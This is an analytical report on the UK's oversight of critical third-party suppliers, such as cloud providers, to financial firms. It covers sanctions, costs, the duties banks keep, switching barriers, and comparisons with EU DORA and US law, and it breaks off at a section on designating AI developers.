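| Condition on a service | The provider can keep its 20 banks only if it tests every major update on a separate system first |
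| Ban on existing business | All 20 banks have to leave, probably over a long transition |

The regulators can impose a ban on the provider, its financial customers, or both. The ban can cover a single service and end when the provider fixes the problem.

The regulators cannot fine providers. Two respondents to a consultation on enforcement raised this as a concern, and the Bank of England's summary of responses confirms that the Act contains no such power. The FCA considered the question outside the scope of its consultation because Parliament had set the limits. The Bank's overview page, *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, can give the opposite impression because it links to an enforcement policy with "Financial penalties" in its title.

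A bank that keeps using a banned service breaks the Act, and the regulators can fine banks. If a bank and its provider both ignored a ban, the regulators could presumably fine only the bank. Financial firms cannot use section 138D, the Act's usual route, to claim damages from a provider that breaks the rules, so they have to rely on their contracts.

Before a censure or ban, the regulator sends a warning notice, considers the reply and sends a decision notice. The provider can try to settle, usually in talks lasting about 28 days. If it contests a case brought by the Bank or the PRA, a committee of outsiders decides. The provider can then go to the Upper Tribunal, which considers the case afresh. Banks affected by a ban can also go to the tribunal, and some might side with the provider to avoid switching providers.

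### Whether a ban is a credible threat

A regulator can impose a ban or condition only if it is satisfied that doing so "will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury designates a provider because losing its services could threaten that stability or confidence, so an immediate ban on one of the large cloud companies would almost certainly fail the test.

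A ban phased in over several years might be acceptable, since customers would not suffer a sudden outage. Under the enforcement policy, the regulators should consider whether other providers are available and whether customers need a transition period. But customers would still bear much of the punishment. Suppose 20 banks each pay the provider £5 million a year and would each have to spend £20 million to move. The ban would eventually cost the provider £100 million a year in sales, but the banks would first have to spend £400 million. If they all moved to the same competitor, the ban would also recreate the concentration there.

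Five respondents warned that enforcement, especially bans, could hurt financial firms and their customers. The FCA accepted that firms might struggle to find another provider and promised to take this into account. Another respondent asked when the FCA would impose conditions, and it said it could not specify the circumstances.

Regulators can more credibly threaten smaller measures. A ban on new customers would slow a provider's growth without disrupting existing customers. The Act does not confine bans to systemic services, so a regulator might also be able to stop a provider from selling banks a less important product until it repaired a faulty database. The regulator would have to show that the ban was appropriate.

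Directions are probably the most useful power in practice, because the regulators can tell a provider exactly what to fix. But the sanctions for disobeying one would again be censure and restrictions on the provider's business, so a direction is only as strong a threat as those sanctions.

### How three regulators act together

The regulators issued three identical sets of rules because each has its own power to make them. All three sets apply to every critical third party, whichever financial firms it serves. The Act requires the regulators to coordinate and to consult one another before using any of their powers over a provider.

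The FCA and Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) explains how the regulators plan to coordinate their oversight. They meet in a coordination forum, which has no legal powers. They expect to oversee most providers jointly, but can choose one regulator to lead, which might suit a provider whose customers are nearly all regulated by the FCA. The lead regulator would be the provider's main contact and would request information from it. Under joint oversight, the regulators are also supposed to agree on who asks for what, so that a provider doesn't have to answer the same question three times.

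One respondent asked how the regulators would stay aligned when none of them has the final say. The FCA pointed to the memorandum, which has no procedure for breaking a deadlock and allows each regulator to act alone or stay out of a joint action, although the regulators expect this to be exceptional. If the FCA wanted to restrict a provider and the Bank thought this would unsettle markets, the FCA would have to consult the Bank but could legally go ahead if it was itself satisfied that financial stability was not at risk. Open disagreement seems unlikely, partly because the three regulators' governing bodies share some members.

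### Providers based abroad

Three of the first four designated companies are in Ireland or Luxembourg, and all four belong to American groups. The regulators can enforce their rules only against the designated company, but they can ask other companies in its group for information and commission skilled person reports on them.

A demand for information can be hard to enforce abroad. If an American parent refused to hand over its records, a British warrant would not get investigators into a data centre in Virginia. The regulators could put pressure on the designated subsidiary, but it may have little control over its parent. Foreign law could also prevent disclosure. The regulators accept that a provider may not be free to share what it has told authorities elsewhere, and they may ask those authorities directly. The UK regulators signed a cooperation agreement with the EU's financial supervisors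 in January 2026, according to the Bank of England's *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026).

A foreign court might also refuse to recognise a provider's immunity from damages claims if the provider harmed a customer in that country by following a British direction.

If a group moved its UK contracts to another subsidiary, the rules would not apply to that subsidiary until the Treasury designated it. The regulators expect providers to tell them about significant changes in corporate structure, which should give them some warning.

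The regulators' surest way around these obstacles is to act through the provider's customers. They can forbid UK banks to buy a service, or attach conditions to its use, without help from a foreign court. A ban must still pass the stability test, so it works best when the banks can manage without the service.

### Action since July 2026

There appears to be no public record of a censure or ban against any of the nine critical third parties. Both sanctions involve publication, so the regulators could not have imposed one secretly.

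The silence is much weaker evidence of whether the regulators have used their other powers. The Bank and the PRA do not ordinarily disclose an investigation before deciding whether to issue a warning notice, and the Act does not require regulators to publish a direction to a provider. After the Google Cloud outage of 20 October, the regulators could have demanded records or commissioned a skilled person report without outsiders knowing.

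An early punishment would have been surprising anyway. In a provider's first year, the regulators concentrate on learning how resilient it is.

### Costs and fees

The official estimates of what the regime costs come from the Bank of England's *Appendix 6* (2023), a cost-benefit analysis of the draft rules.

| Cost | Estimate per provider |
|---|---|
| Preparing to comply | £660,000 to £930,000, once |
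| Continuing to comply | About £500,000 a year |
| A skilled person review | £1.1 million each time |

One review would therefore cost more than two years of ordinary compliance. The analysis assumed that 20 critical third parties would together spend about £10 million a year. At the same rate, the nine in Wraight's count would spend about £4.5 million a year.

These figures are based on limited evidence. The regulators surveyed suppliers in 2022 and received 19 responses, only 12 of which included information on costs. They doubted that this sample was representative, so they also used estimates from 45 large financial firms of what similar resilience rules would cost them. The actual costs could be lower if providers already meet some of the requirements or are preparing for foreign rules.

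Twelve respondents thought the regulators had underestimated the costs, but none gave their own estimate of the total. One warned about the expense of changing contracts before they were due for renewal, and later discussions put the legal fees at about £1 million. The regulators replied that providers could wait for the normal renewal dates. Nine respondents said that financial firms would also have to spend money dealing with providers' requests for information.

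The regulators estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs by £5 million to £62 million a year. To show how expensive failures can be, they cited incidents at Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 (£158 million), Tesco Bank in 2016 (£22.7 million) and TSB in 2018 (£387.5 million), all in 2023 prices. All three involved individual banking groups, so they are weak evidence of what a shared cloud outage would cost or how much of that cost oversight would prevent. But the regime would not have to prevent many such incidents to pay for itself. Ongoing compliance by 20 providers would cost £10 million a year in total, so avoiding one failure as expensive as TSB's would cover nearly 39 years of it.

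Any oversight fees would add to these compliance costs. The regulators do not appear to have charged any yet. Their consultation on how to recover their own costs runs until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News. They have asked for data on providers' income, which suggests that larger providers might pay more.

### Too weak or too heavy

The regulators can issue a public statement about a provider or restrict its business, but they have no power in between, such as the daily penalty payments that EU authorities can impose. The anonymous IT professional who wondered whether the regime "has teeth" therefore had reason to. A fine could hurt a provider without forcing its customers to move, but it would have to be very large to matter to Amazon or Microsoft, and only Parliament could give the regulators the power to impose one.

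Censure may still be a stronger sanction than it seems, because cloud companies sell reliability to customers all over the world. If the Bank of England said that one of them had neglected its backups, the company would have difficulty explaining this to a foreign customer, such as a bank in Singapore. The statement would matter less to British banks that could not switch providers.

Those who think the regime is too heavy worry about its effect on competition as well as its cost. Five respondents thought designation would put providers at a disadvantage to competitors without the same obligations, and seven asked whether suppliers might refuse to offer some services to avoid it. Nine feared the opposite, that banks would treat designation as a sign of quality and flock to the largest providers. Four of these nine wanted other suppliers to be able to volunteer for designation, but the Act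 has no procedure for that.

The regulators have barred providers from implying that designation is an endorsement, although a provider may say that it is a critical third party. They also argued that compliance costs might offset any advantage from designation, and considered it very unlikely that suppliers would withdraw. In July 2026 Sarah Breeden again called the regulators' approach "proportionate", according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Banks may end up paying some of the providers' costs through higher prices, but their trade body, UK Finance, welcomed the plan for a "comprehensive oversight regime".

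The big cloud companies' complaint about cost is hard to sustain, since the official estimate of £500,000 a year is tiny beside their revenues. A smaller supplier such as Form3 has a better case. The regulators based their estimates on companies the size of a large financial firm, and many of the tasks, such as writing self-assessments and holding exercises, do not shrink in proportion to a supplier's income. A ban on serving financial firms would also be a far greater threat to a company that sells to almost no one else.

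## What banks and insurers must still do themselves

Banks and insurers remain accountable to their own supervisors under the regime, which gives them no new duties. If a bank can't make payments because its cloud provider has failed, the regulators can still hold the bank and its senior managers responsible. In their joint supervisory statement, the Bank of England and the other regulators wrote that the regime "does not eliminate, reduce nor replace the accountability of firms".

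### From choosing a supplier to leaving it

Before signing a contract, a bank has to decide how important the arrangement is and investigate every potential supplier in proportion to the risk, whether or not the Treasury has designated the supplier. For example, before moving its account balances to a cloud database, a bank would look at the provider's finances, security, subcontractors and data centres. It would also negotiate the right to audit the provider and obtain information from it.

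The bank must then identify its important business services. These are services to people outside the bank, such as making payments for customers. Payments may depend on the cloud database, but the database is not itself an important business service, because the bank does not provide it to customers.

For each important service, the bank sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it could accept. It may need two for the same service, because the PRA focuses on the bank's soundness and the FCA on harm to customers. For example, customers might suffer serious harm after three hours without payments, while the bank might not be in danger until the next day.

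The bank also has to map the people, systems and suppliers behind each service, and test whether it could stay within its tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption. Since 31 March 2025, banks and most insurers have had to be able to stay within tolerance in such a disruption. Critical third parties have no such explicit duty, but a bank with a three-hour tolerance can't excuse a longer outage by pointing to its provider's four-hour limit.

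Finally, the bank needs a plan for leaving an important supplier. The PRA expects the plan to cover a planned exit, perhaps to get a better price, and a "stressed" exit after the supplier has failed. The bank might move to another provider or bring the work in-house. The plan is much harder to test than to write, because a full rehearsal would require the bank to move its systems.

### Where the provider's responsibility ends

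Cloud contracts often follow the shared responsibility model. In the invented example, the provider is responsible for running the database, and each bank is responsible for deciding who can log in, what to store and whether to pay for a second copy.

The faulty update of September 2027 was the provider's responsibility, and none of the 20 banks could have prevented it. A bank would be responsible if it gave too many employees permission to delete records and one of them erased a day's payments by mistake. The database would have worked correctly, and the other 19 banks would be unaffected. The regulators do not expect a critical third party to take over responsibilities that clearly belong to its customers.

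A cloud provider and a financial firm can share responsibility for the effects of an outage. When a power problem hit one Google Cloud zone in London in October 2026, Google was responsible for the power, but a bank that had chosen to run everything in that zone would share responsibility for what happened to its customers.

The regulators' main objection to the model is that it "is not designed with systemic risk in mind". Suppose 20 banks have the database contract, and each gets £10,000 off its bill after a four-hour outage. This may be a reasonable bargain between one bank and the provider. But the outage costs the provider only £200,000 in discounts, and no contract compensates a 21st bank that was waiting for payments from the other 20. The provider also has its reputation to protect, but its contracts alone give it little reason to spend millions on preventing the outage. The rules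 for critical third parties are an attempt to fill this gap.

### Reports and registers from March 2027

From 18 March 2027, financial firms will have to report serious operational incidents and important supplier arrangements in a standard form. The three regulators developed the policy together, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026) contains the version for banks and insurers.

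A bank must report an incident that threatens its safety and soundness. When deciding whether to report, insurers must also consider the protection of policyholders, and systemically important banks and certain insurers must consider the stability of the UK financial sector. Firms do not have to report near misses. Seven respondents to the consultation wanted to limit reports to incidents affecting important business services, but the Prudential Regulation Authority refused because incidents elsewhere in a firm could be just as dangerous.

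The regulators expect the first report within 24 hours of the firm deciding that the incident is serious enough to report. The firm updates the same report as it learns more and completes it within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 if it needs longer. The extra time could matter in a cloud outage, because a critical third party's own final report is also normally due within 30 working days, so in the invented outage a bank might learn the root causes on the day its report was due.

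The supplier rules cover any arrangement that a firm considers material, including purchases that are not outsourcing. A firm must notify the regulators before entering or significantly changing such an arrangement, but it does not need their approval. Banks, building societies, large investment firms, insurers and credit unions with at least £50 million in assets must also submit a register of all their material arrangements once a year. The FCA will collect registers from the branches of overseas banks and share them with the PRA.

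The most useful part of the register may be its ranking of suppliers within each supply chain. The table shows four invented entries, with direct suppliers at rank 1 and their own suppliers at rank 2.

| Firm and service | Rank 1 | Rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A, card payments | Payments software company | Cloud provider P |
| Bank B, account balances | Cloud provider P | Data centre owner |
| Insurer C, claims | Claims software company | Cloud provider P |
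| Bank D, fraud checks | Cloud provider Q | Chip maker |

A list of direct suppliers would show that only Bank B depends on provider P. With the second rank included, the regulators can see that three of the four firms depend on it, though Bank A and Insurer C might not know that they share a supplier. The regulators plan to use this information to find weak points and decide which providers to recommend for designation.

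The register will have gaps. Firms decide for themselves which arrangements are material, so two banks may treat the same supplier differently. A bank need only take "reasonable steps" to get information from its suppliers, and one respondent warned that suppliers might not provide enough to complete the form. If a supplier has no Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for companies, firms can enter "N/A", which could make it harder to recognise the same subcontractor under two names. Even so, the register should be much better than the patchy data regulators have used so far.

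Three respondents opposed the ranking, and several thought the policy might cost more than the PRA had estimated. The PRA cut the number of questions and exempted smaller credit unions from the supplier notifications, but it kept the ranking.

### Why so few customers leave

If designation does not free banks from planning an exit, it matters whether they could carry one out. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), provides the best evidence. It found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year, though this figure covers customers in general, not just financial firms.

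The CMA found that financial and technical barriers discouraged customers from leaving, and concluded that competition was not working well. A low switching rate alone doesn't prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers also stay.

Cloud providers have charged "egress fees" for moving data out. These fees affect small customers most, along with those that store a lot of data relative to what they spend. They are probably not the main obstacle to leaving a provider for a large bank. If a bank moved five million gigabytes of data at 4p each, it would pay £200,000. If it also needed 50 engineers for two years to adapt its software, at £100,000 each per year, their work would cost £10 million.

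Software needs adapting to run on another provider's cloud because each provider's services have different features and interfaces. A bank that built its payments system around one provider's database can't assume that another database will respond to the same commands or recover from a failure in the same way. Its engineers may also have to learn the new cloud. A bank could avoid some of this work by using only features that every provider offers, but it would give up some of the ready-made tools that attracted it to the cloud.

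Microsoft's software licences are another obstacle. The CMA found that Microsoft can charge AWS and Google more for some of its software than it charges some of its own cloud customers. A bank that relies on that software may therefore pay more to run it on a rival's cloud.

A bank with several years and enough money could still make a planned exit, but leaving during an outage would be much harder. Over a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second, the five million gigabytes would take more than six weeks to move, and the failed provider might not be able to send them at all. To survive an outage, the bank needs a working copy somewhere else before the outage starts.

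### Running on more than one cloud

The cheapest protection is usually a copy in another zone or region of the same cloud. This helps if the power fails locally, but not if a fault affects the provider's services everywhere or the provider becomes insolvent.

A bank can also divide its work between two clouds, for example by keeping balances on one and fraud checks on the other. This may reduce its dependence on each provider but make payments less reliable. If each cloud is down for five hours a year at different times, and every payment needs both, payments stop for ten hours instead of five.

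A full copy on a second cloud avoids this problem but creates others. If the bank waits for both clouds to record each payment, payments take longer, especially when the data centres are far apart. If it doesn't wait, it may lose the last few seconds of payments when the main cloud fails. The bank also has to keep both copies secure, update them together and train staff on both. A mistake in the switching system could take down a service that was working.

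A small backup may be a better compromise. A bank that pays £5 million a year for its main cloud might not pay the same again for a complete copy, but it might spend £1 million on a simple system that can show balances and make basic payments. Monzo's separate backup bank takes this approach, and it does not rely on exactly the same software as the main bank.

The CMA found that large cloud customers are more likely than small ones to use several clouds, but generally still do most of their spending with one main provider. A bank that uses three clouds may therefore still find that its payments stop if one of them fails.

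### What the competition regulator has done since

The CMA's investigators recommended in July 2025 that it consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status would let the CMA impose specific requirements on them, such as making their services work better with other clouds.

In March 2026, the CMA's board accepted voluntary steps from AWS and Microsoft and decided not to open a formal cloud investigation for now. *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists the steps. UK customers can move their data without egress fees for at least 180 days, even if they are leaving only one service. Customers that use several clouds pay no more than the provider's cost for standard transfers between them. AWS and Microsoft also promised direct connections to each other's data centres and Google's.

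The two companies would probably have made some of these changes anyway. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* explains that cloud providers had introduced free switching programmes in response to the EU's Data Act. The CMA wrote that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

Critics doubted that the voluntary arrangements would have much effect. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, said they "will not provide real impact", according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. Civo competes with Microsoft and Amazon and would gain from tougher action. But *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) also dismisses the removal of egress fees as "benignly unproductive". This seems about right for large banks, because rewriting and testing software costs far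 more than moving data. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce that work somewhat, which could eventually help banks more than the fee cuts.

The CMA reviewed progress on 16 October. AWS and Microsoft had dropped switching fees and started connecting their data centres to rivals', but the CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and move systems between them (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA has not ruled out a full investigation and plans another update in spring 2027. In November it asked people with technical experience to respond to questions about these problems by 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026).

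The CMA is handling the dispute over Microsoft's licences through a separate, more formal process. In October it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Microsoft disagreed, saying its products were open and worked with others, Stanciuc reports. If the CMA confirms the status, it could act on the licences and make it cheaper to run Microsoft software on another cloud.

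### Complacency and steering

Some critics fear that banks will check their cloud providers less carefully once the regulators oversee those providers. A bank's risk team could easily decide that the Bank of England is better placed to question Amazon, and do the minimum itself.

Regulators still hold the bank accountable, and they can fine its executives as well as the bank itself. This gives executives a personal reason to keep questioning how outsourced services are run. After TSB's failed IT migration, the PRA fined both the bank and its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, who paid £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB supervised its outsourcing properly.

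A bank that is accountable for its resilience may still assess it poorly. For example, it might treat a provider's test results as proof of its own resilience. Those results would show how quickly the provider can restore its database, but not whether the bank's applications would reconnect or its staff could clear the queue of payments.

One concern is that designation will steer banks toward designated suppliers because they seem safer. Despite the ban on presenting designation as an endorsement, a bank may still reasonably prefer a designated supplier because it has to share its test results and self-assessments. A smaller competitor could offer similar information voluntarily, but it would have to pay for the tests.

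It is too early to know whether either effect is happening. Because so few customers switch providers, steering would probably appear first in where banks put new systems, which the annual registers could eventually show. But steering would be hard to separate from the growth the largest providers would have had anyway.

### Safer dependence or less dependence

A more basic criticism, which is largely true, is that the regime makes dependence on a few providers safer without reducing it. The regulators' stated aim is to manage the risks of failure, and they assume that incidents are inevitable. They set no limit on how many banks may use the same provider. If their oversight works, it may encourage banks to move more of their systems to these providers.

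The regulators can reply that reducing dependence for its own sake could do harm. Requiring small banks to split their systems between providers might raise their costs, complicate their technology and cause more outages. The requirement for an orderly exit also gives customers some help with leaving a provider.

That reply is convincing for an individual bank but less so for the financial system, because a choice that is sensible for one bank can increase the number of banks that would fail together.

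Easier switching and direct links between clouds could make finance more resilient, but the Competition and Markets Authority wrote in March that it was not its job to "establish the appropriate level of resilience for the market". It left that question to the government, which has designated the largest providers but has not said how much dependence on them is too much.

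## How other laws oversee the same companies

When the Treasury designated its first four cloud providers in July 2026, all four groups had already been under EU financial oversight for eight months. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives this job to the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs): the European Banking Authority, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority. American bank regulators can examine the same companies under a 1962 law, and a UK cyber security bill that is nearly through Parliament would add more duties.

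### How the EU chooses and oversees suppliers

Under DORA, every financial firm must keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. The ESAs first collected these registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then applied four criteria, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists as how much damage a large failure would do to financial services, how important the supplier's client firms are, how far those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. A supplier that the ESAs leave out can apply for designation, whereas suppliers cannot apply under UK law.

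One of the three European Supervisory Authorities acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier. The choice depends on which type of financial firm holds most of the assets among the supplier's customers, so the European Banking Authority leads if banks do. Joint examination teams carry out the work. XBRL International's *ESAS unveil guide to DORA oversight for critical tech providers* (2025) describes a yearly cycle of risk assessment, in-depth examinations, recommendations and checks on what the supplier did about them. National authorities still supervise the banks and insurers themselves.

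The lead overseer can demand information, investigate a supplier and inspect its premises. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the lead overseer can impose a daily penalty payment until it complies, for up to six months. Article 35 of DORA, which Springlex (2022) reproduces, caps each day's payment at 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover. A supplier with a turnover of €100 billion a year could owe about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

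The lead overseer can use these payments to force a supplier to admit inspectors and hand over documents, but not to follow a recommendation. The UK regulators could direct the invented cloud provider to make its Irish backup site independent of the London login system. The lead overseer could only recommend this, and the provider would have 60 days to accept or explain why not. If the explanation was inadequate, the lead overseer could publicise the refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors could then make banks suspend or stop using the service.

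DORA is stricter than the UK regime about where a supplier is based. EU financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, whereas the UK requires only an address where the regulators can send legal documents.

### The 19 suppliers on the first EU list

The ESAs published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers on 18 November 2025. It includes all four groups that later received the UK's first designations (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*), but some of the legal entities differ.

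| Group | Company the UK designated | Company the EU designated |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | The same |
| Google | Google Cloud EMEA Limited | The same |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | The same |
| Oracle | Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Oracle Nederland B.V. |

The other 15 are Accenture, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, NTT DATA, Orange, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. Bloomberg is also among the five suppliers the UK added in November 2026, so five groups are on both lists.

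The two regimes differ in more than their choice of companies.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury, usually after the regulators recommend a supplier | The three ESAs |
| Who can qualify | Suppliers of any service to financial firms, though most rules cover only systemic services | Suppliers of ICT services |
| Who oversees | Three regulators, usually jointly | One lead overseer, with joint teams |
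| What binds the supplier | Rules and directions | Demands for information and access, but not recommendations |
| Sanctions on the supplier | Censure, conditions and bans, but no fines | Daily penalty payments for refusing to cooperate, and publicity |
| Companies | Nine by November 2026 | 19 on the first list |

The difference between the EU's 19 designations and the UK's nine is poor evidence that the EU is stricter or that European finance depends on more suppliers. The EU list includes telecoms companies, data centre owners and IT consultancies, none of which the UK has designated. The UK regulators can still reach some of these indirectly, for instance if a data centre owner is a Key Nth party provider to one of the nine. The UK list includes payments specialists, such as Form3, that are not on the EU's. DORA excludes suppliers that work in only one member state for firms active only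 there, so a purely national payments platform would not qualify however important it was. The UK is also adding suppliers in stages, while the EU published its first 19 at once and has to update the list every year.

The EU named its first suppliers ten months after DORA took effect, while the UK took eighteen months from the start of its own rules. The EU's registers probably helped it move faster. The UK's standard register will not begin until March 2027.

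### What the UK and the EU can tell each other

The UK regulators may need the EU's help to oversee the companies on their list that are in Ireland or Luxembourg. The *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination* between the European Supervisory Authorities and the UK financial authorities sets out how they will cooperate. The UK regulators published it on 14 January 2026.

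For a supplier that both sides have designated, each side promises to use its "best endeavours" to pass on information the other needs for its oversight, even without a request. For other suppliers, each side may share information but doesn't promise to. Read literally, the definition of a supplier designated by both sides covers only a company on both lists, which would exclude Oracle because the two sides designated different Oracle companies. They would probably still treat the group as one supplier, since that is plainly the purpose.

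The memorandum lets the UK regulators and the ESAs share inspection plans, assessments of whether a supplier is complying, planned rule changes and, in an emergency, a supplier's incident reports. The UK regulators should also tell the ESAs when they appoint investigators to look into a supplier on both lists, and later whether they will punish it. EU officials may therefore know about a British investigation long before the public does. In return, the ESAs should tell the UK regulators when a supplier ignores a recommendation or incurs a penalty payment.

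The inspection procedure is more cautious. If the UK regulators wanted to visit the invented provider's backup site in Ireland, they would give the ESAs at least six weeks' notice, or three if urgent, and the ESAs would try to help. An EU inspection of the London data centres would need the provider's consent and no objection from the UK. If the UK regulators did not reply within 15 business days, the ESAs could assume they agreed.

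The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and either side can refuse a request that would break its own law, be unduly burdensome or conflict with the public interest. It also does not let either side accept the other's oversight as a substitute for its own, so a cloud provider still has to satisfy the UK regulators even if an EU examination finds no problems.

### The older American approach

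The United States has no equivalent of designation. Instead, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can regulate and examine services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank were doing the work itself. Their power comes from the Bank Service Company Act, which Congress passed in 1962, when banks were starting to pay outside companies to process cheques and keep accounts by computer. The Act also requires a bank to notify its agency within 30 days of signing a contract with a supplier or of the service starting, whichever comes first.

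US agencies can examine a supplier without first proving that it matters to the whole financial system, which is an advantage over the British and European systems. They examine some of the largest suppliers jointly and can send their findings to the banks that use those suppliers. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia, years before the UK or the EU had comparable powers over the company.

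The Act applies to services that a bank contracts out, which limits how well it can address concentration. It doesn't cover services to insurers, exchanges or asset managers. It has no test of systemic importance and no equivalent of the maximum tolerable level of disruption. Its list of services, which runs from sorting cheques to "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions", is a poor fit for modern cloud services. Examiners can check whether a supplier is doing a bank's work safely, but the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for assessing what would happen if every bank lost that supplier at once.

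### The UK's cyber security bill

Cloud providers already have duties under the UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which cover cyber security in five sectors (finance is not among them) and some digital services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update these regulations and extend them to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers". According to the bill's impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), the department and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would jointly regulate data centres. The Information Commission, the data protection regulator, would regulate the IT management companies as well as the cloud services it already covers.

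The government proposed in April 2025 that the bill cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Some banks run data centres above the 10-megawatt threshold.

A regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if the company is a direct supplier to an essential service, a digital service or an IT manager, and an attack on its systems could cause disruption that significantly affects the economy or daily life. *Designating critical suppliers* (2026), a government policy paper, gives the example of Synnovis, a pathology company hit by a cyber-attack in June 2024 that disrupted more than 11,000 NHS appointments and operations. Unlike a critical third party, a critical supplier could appeal to a tribunal against its designation, and regulators could fine it.

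The bill isn't law yet. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After it passes, the government will still have to consult on the duties of critical suppliers and set them in further regulations.

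### Avoiding double regulation

UK Finance, the trade body, fears that a supplier could become both a critical third party and a critical supplier for the same work. In its *Evidence to the Public Bill Committee* (2026), it asked for a clause giving financial regulation precedence, as DORA has over NIS2, the EU's general cyber security law. It also asked that other regulators be required to consult the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA before designating a firm those three already regulate.

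The government's answer relies more on regulators' judgement. *Designating critical suppliers* states that a regulator must consider whether other rules could deal with the risk, and must coordinate with other relevant regulators. A company also cannot be a critical supplier for a service that the NIS Regulations already cover directly. This should keep the big providers' cloud services out of the new category, though those services would still be subject to both the NIS Regulations and the financial regulators' rules.

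For a supplier that works only for banks, the danger seems smaller than UK Finance suggests, because banking is not an essential service under the NIS Regulations. But a bank's large data centre could become one, and its suppliers might then qualify as critical suppliers. UK Finance's evidence shows how confusing this could be, since it names the Information Commission as the regulator of banks' data centres in one paragraph and the department and Ofcom in another. Officials at an event described by Slaughter and May promised high thresholds for critical suppliers, and the firm noted that more work was needed to avoid dual regulation of financial institutions with large data centres.

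Others think the bill covers too little. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers in November to widen the scope of cyber security regulation (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

### One global approach or several national ones

In February 2026, Ian Levy, a vice-president of security at Amazon, told MPs that the company was already subject to at least four sets of regulations and regulators, some of which conflicted, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (First sitting)* (2026). Levy, who previously helped set up the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wanted a lead regulator and a single place to report incidents. Matt Houlihan of Cisco, which makes networking equipment, suggested that countries could agree to recognise one another's rules. The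 Treasury designated Amazon five months later, which made the company subject to another set of regulations.

The complaint is easiest to understand with an example of an attack. Suppose that ransomware stops the hypothetical database, that the database has customers in the UK, the EU and the US, and that the cyber bill is in force.

| Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, as a critical third party | The three UK financial regulators and affected UK firms | As soon as practicable |
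| The provider, under the cyber bill | The Information Commission and the National Cyber Security Centre | Within 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72 hours |
| EU banks, under DORA | Their own supervisors | Within four hours of classing the incident as major |
| US banks, under a 2021 rule | Their federal agency | Within 36 hours of deciding that the incident is serious enough |

The provider would also have to answer questions from all these banks, which need its information for their own reports. UK Finance estimates that an international firm can face about 150 reporting requirements after a global incident. Levy added that separate reports in different formats make it hard for the government to form a single picture of the threat. This is a good argument for a common form and a shared portal, neither of which would require any regulator to give up its powers.

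Levy's broader scepticism is less convincing. He told MPs that regulation could not have prevented the October 2025 outage, because the cause was a type of timing fault that is extremely hard to find. He is probably right about the fault. But Amazon also had no established procedure for part of the recovery, and scenario tests are meant to find that kind of gap.

One aim of the regulators' memorandum is to reduce duplicated work through cooperation, but it also states that it does not limit any authority's discretion. It does not explain why, but there is a good case for keeping national powers, because the interests of two financial systems can diverge when a shared provider fails. If the invented provider had only enough engineers to restore one region at a time, the UK regulators would want London restored first and their German counterparts would want Frankfurt. A supplier can also be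 critical in one country and marginal in another, as Form3 may be. If the UK relied on the EU's oversight instead of its own, it could ask the lead overseer to get a weakness fixed, but the lead overseer could only recommend the repair.

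## Whether AI companies should be designated too

By early December 2026 the Treasury had not designated any company whose main business is developing AI models. It had designated companies in the Amazon, Google and Microsoft groups, which build their own models and sell other developers' models through their clouds. The regulators may therefore already oversee some of the AI that banks use, but they lack direct power over specialist developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

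### What MPs asked for

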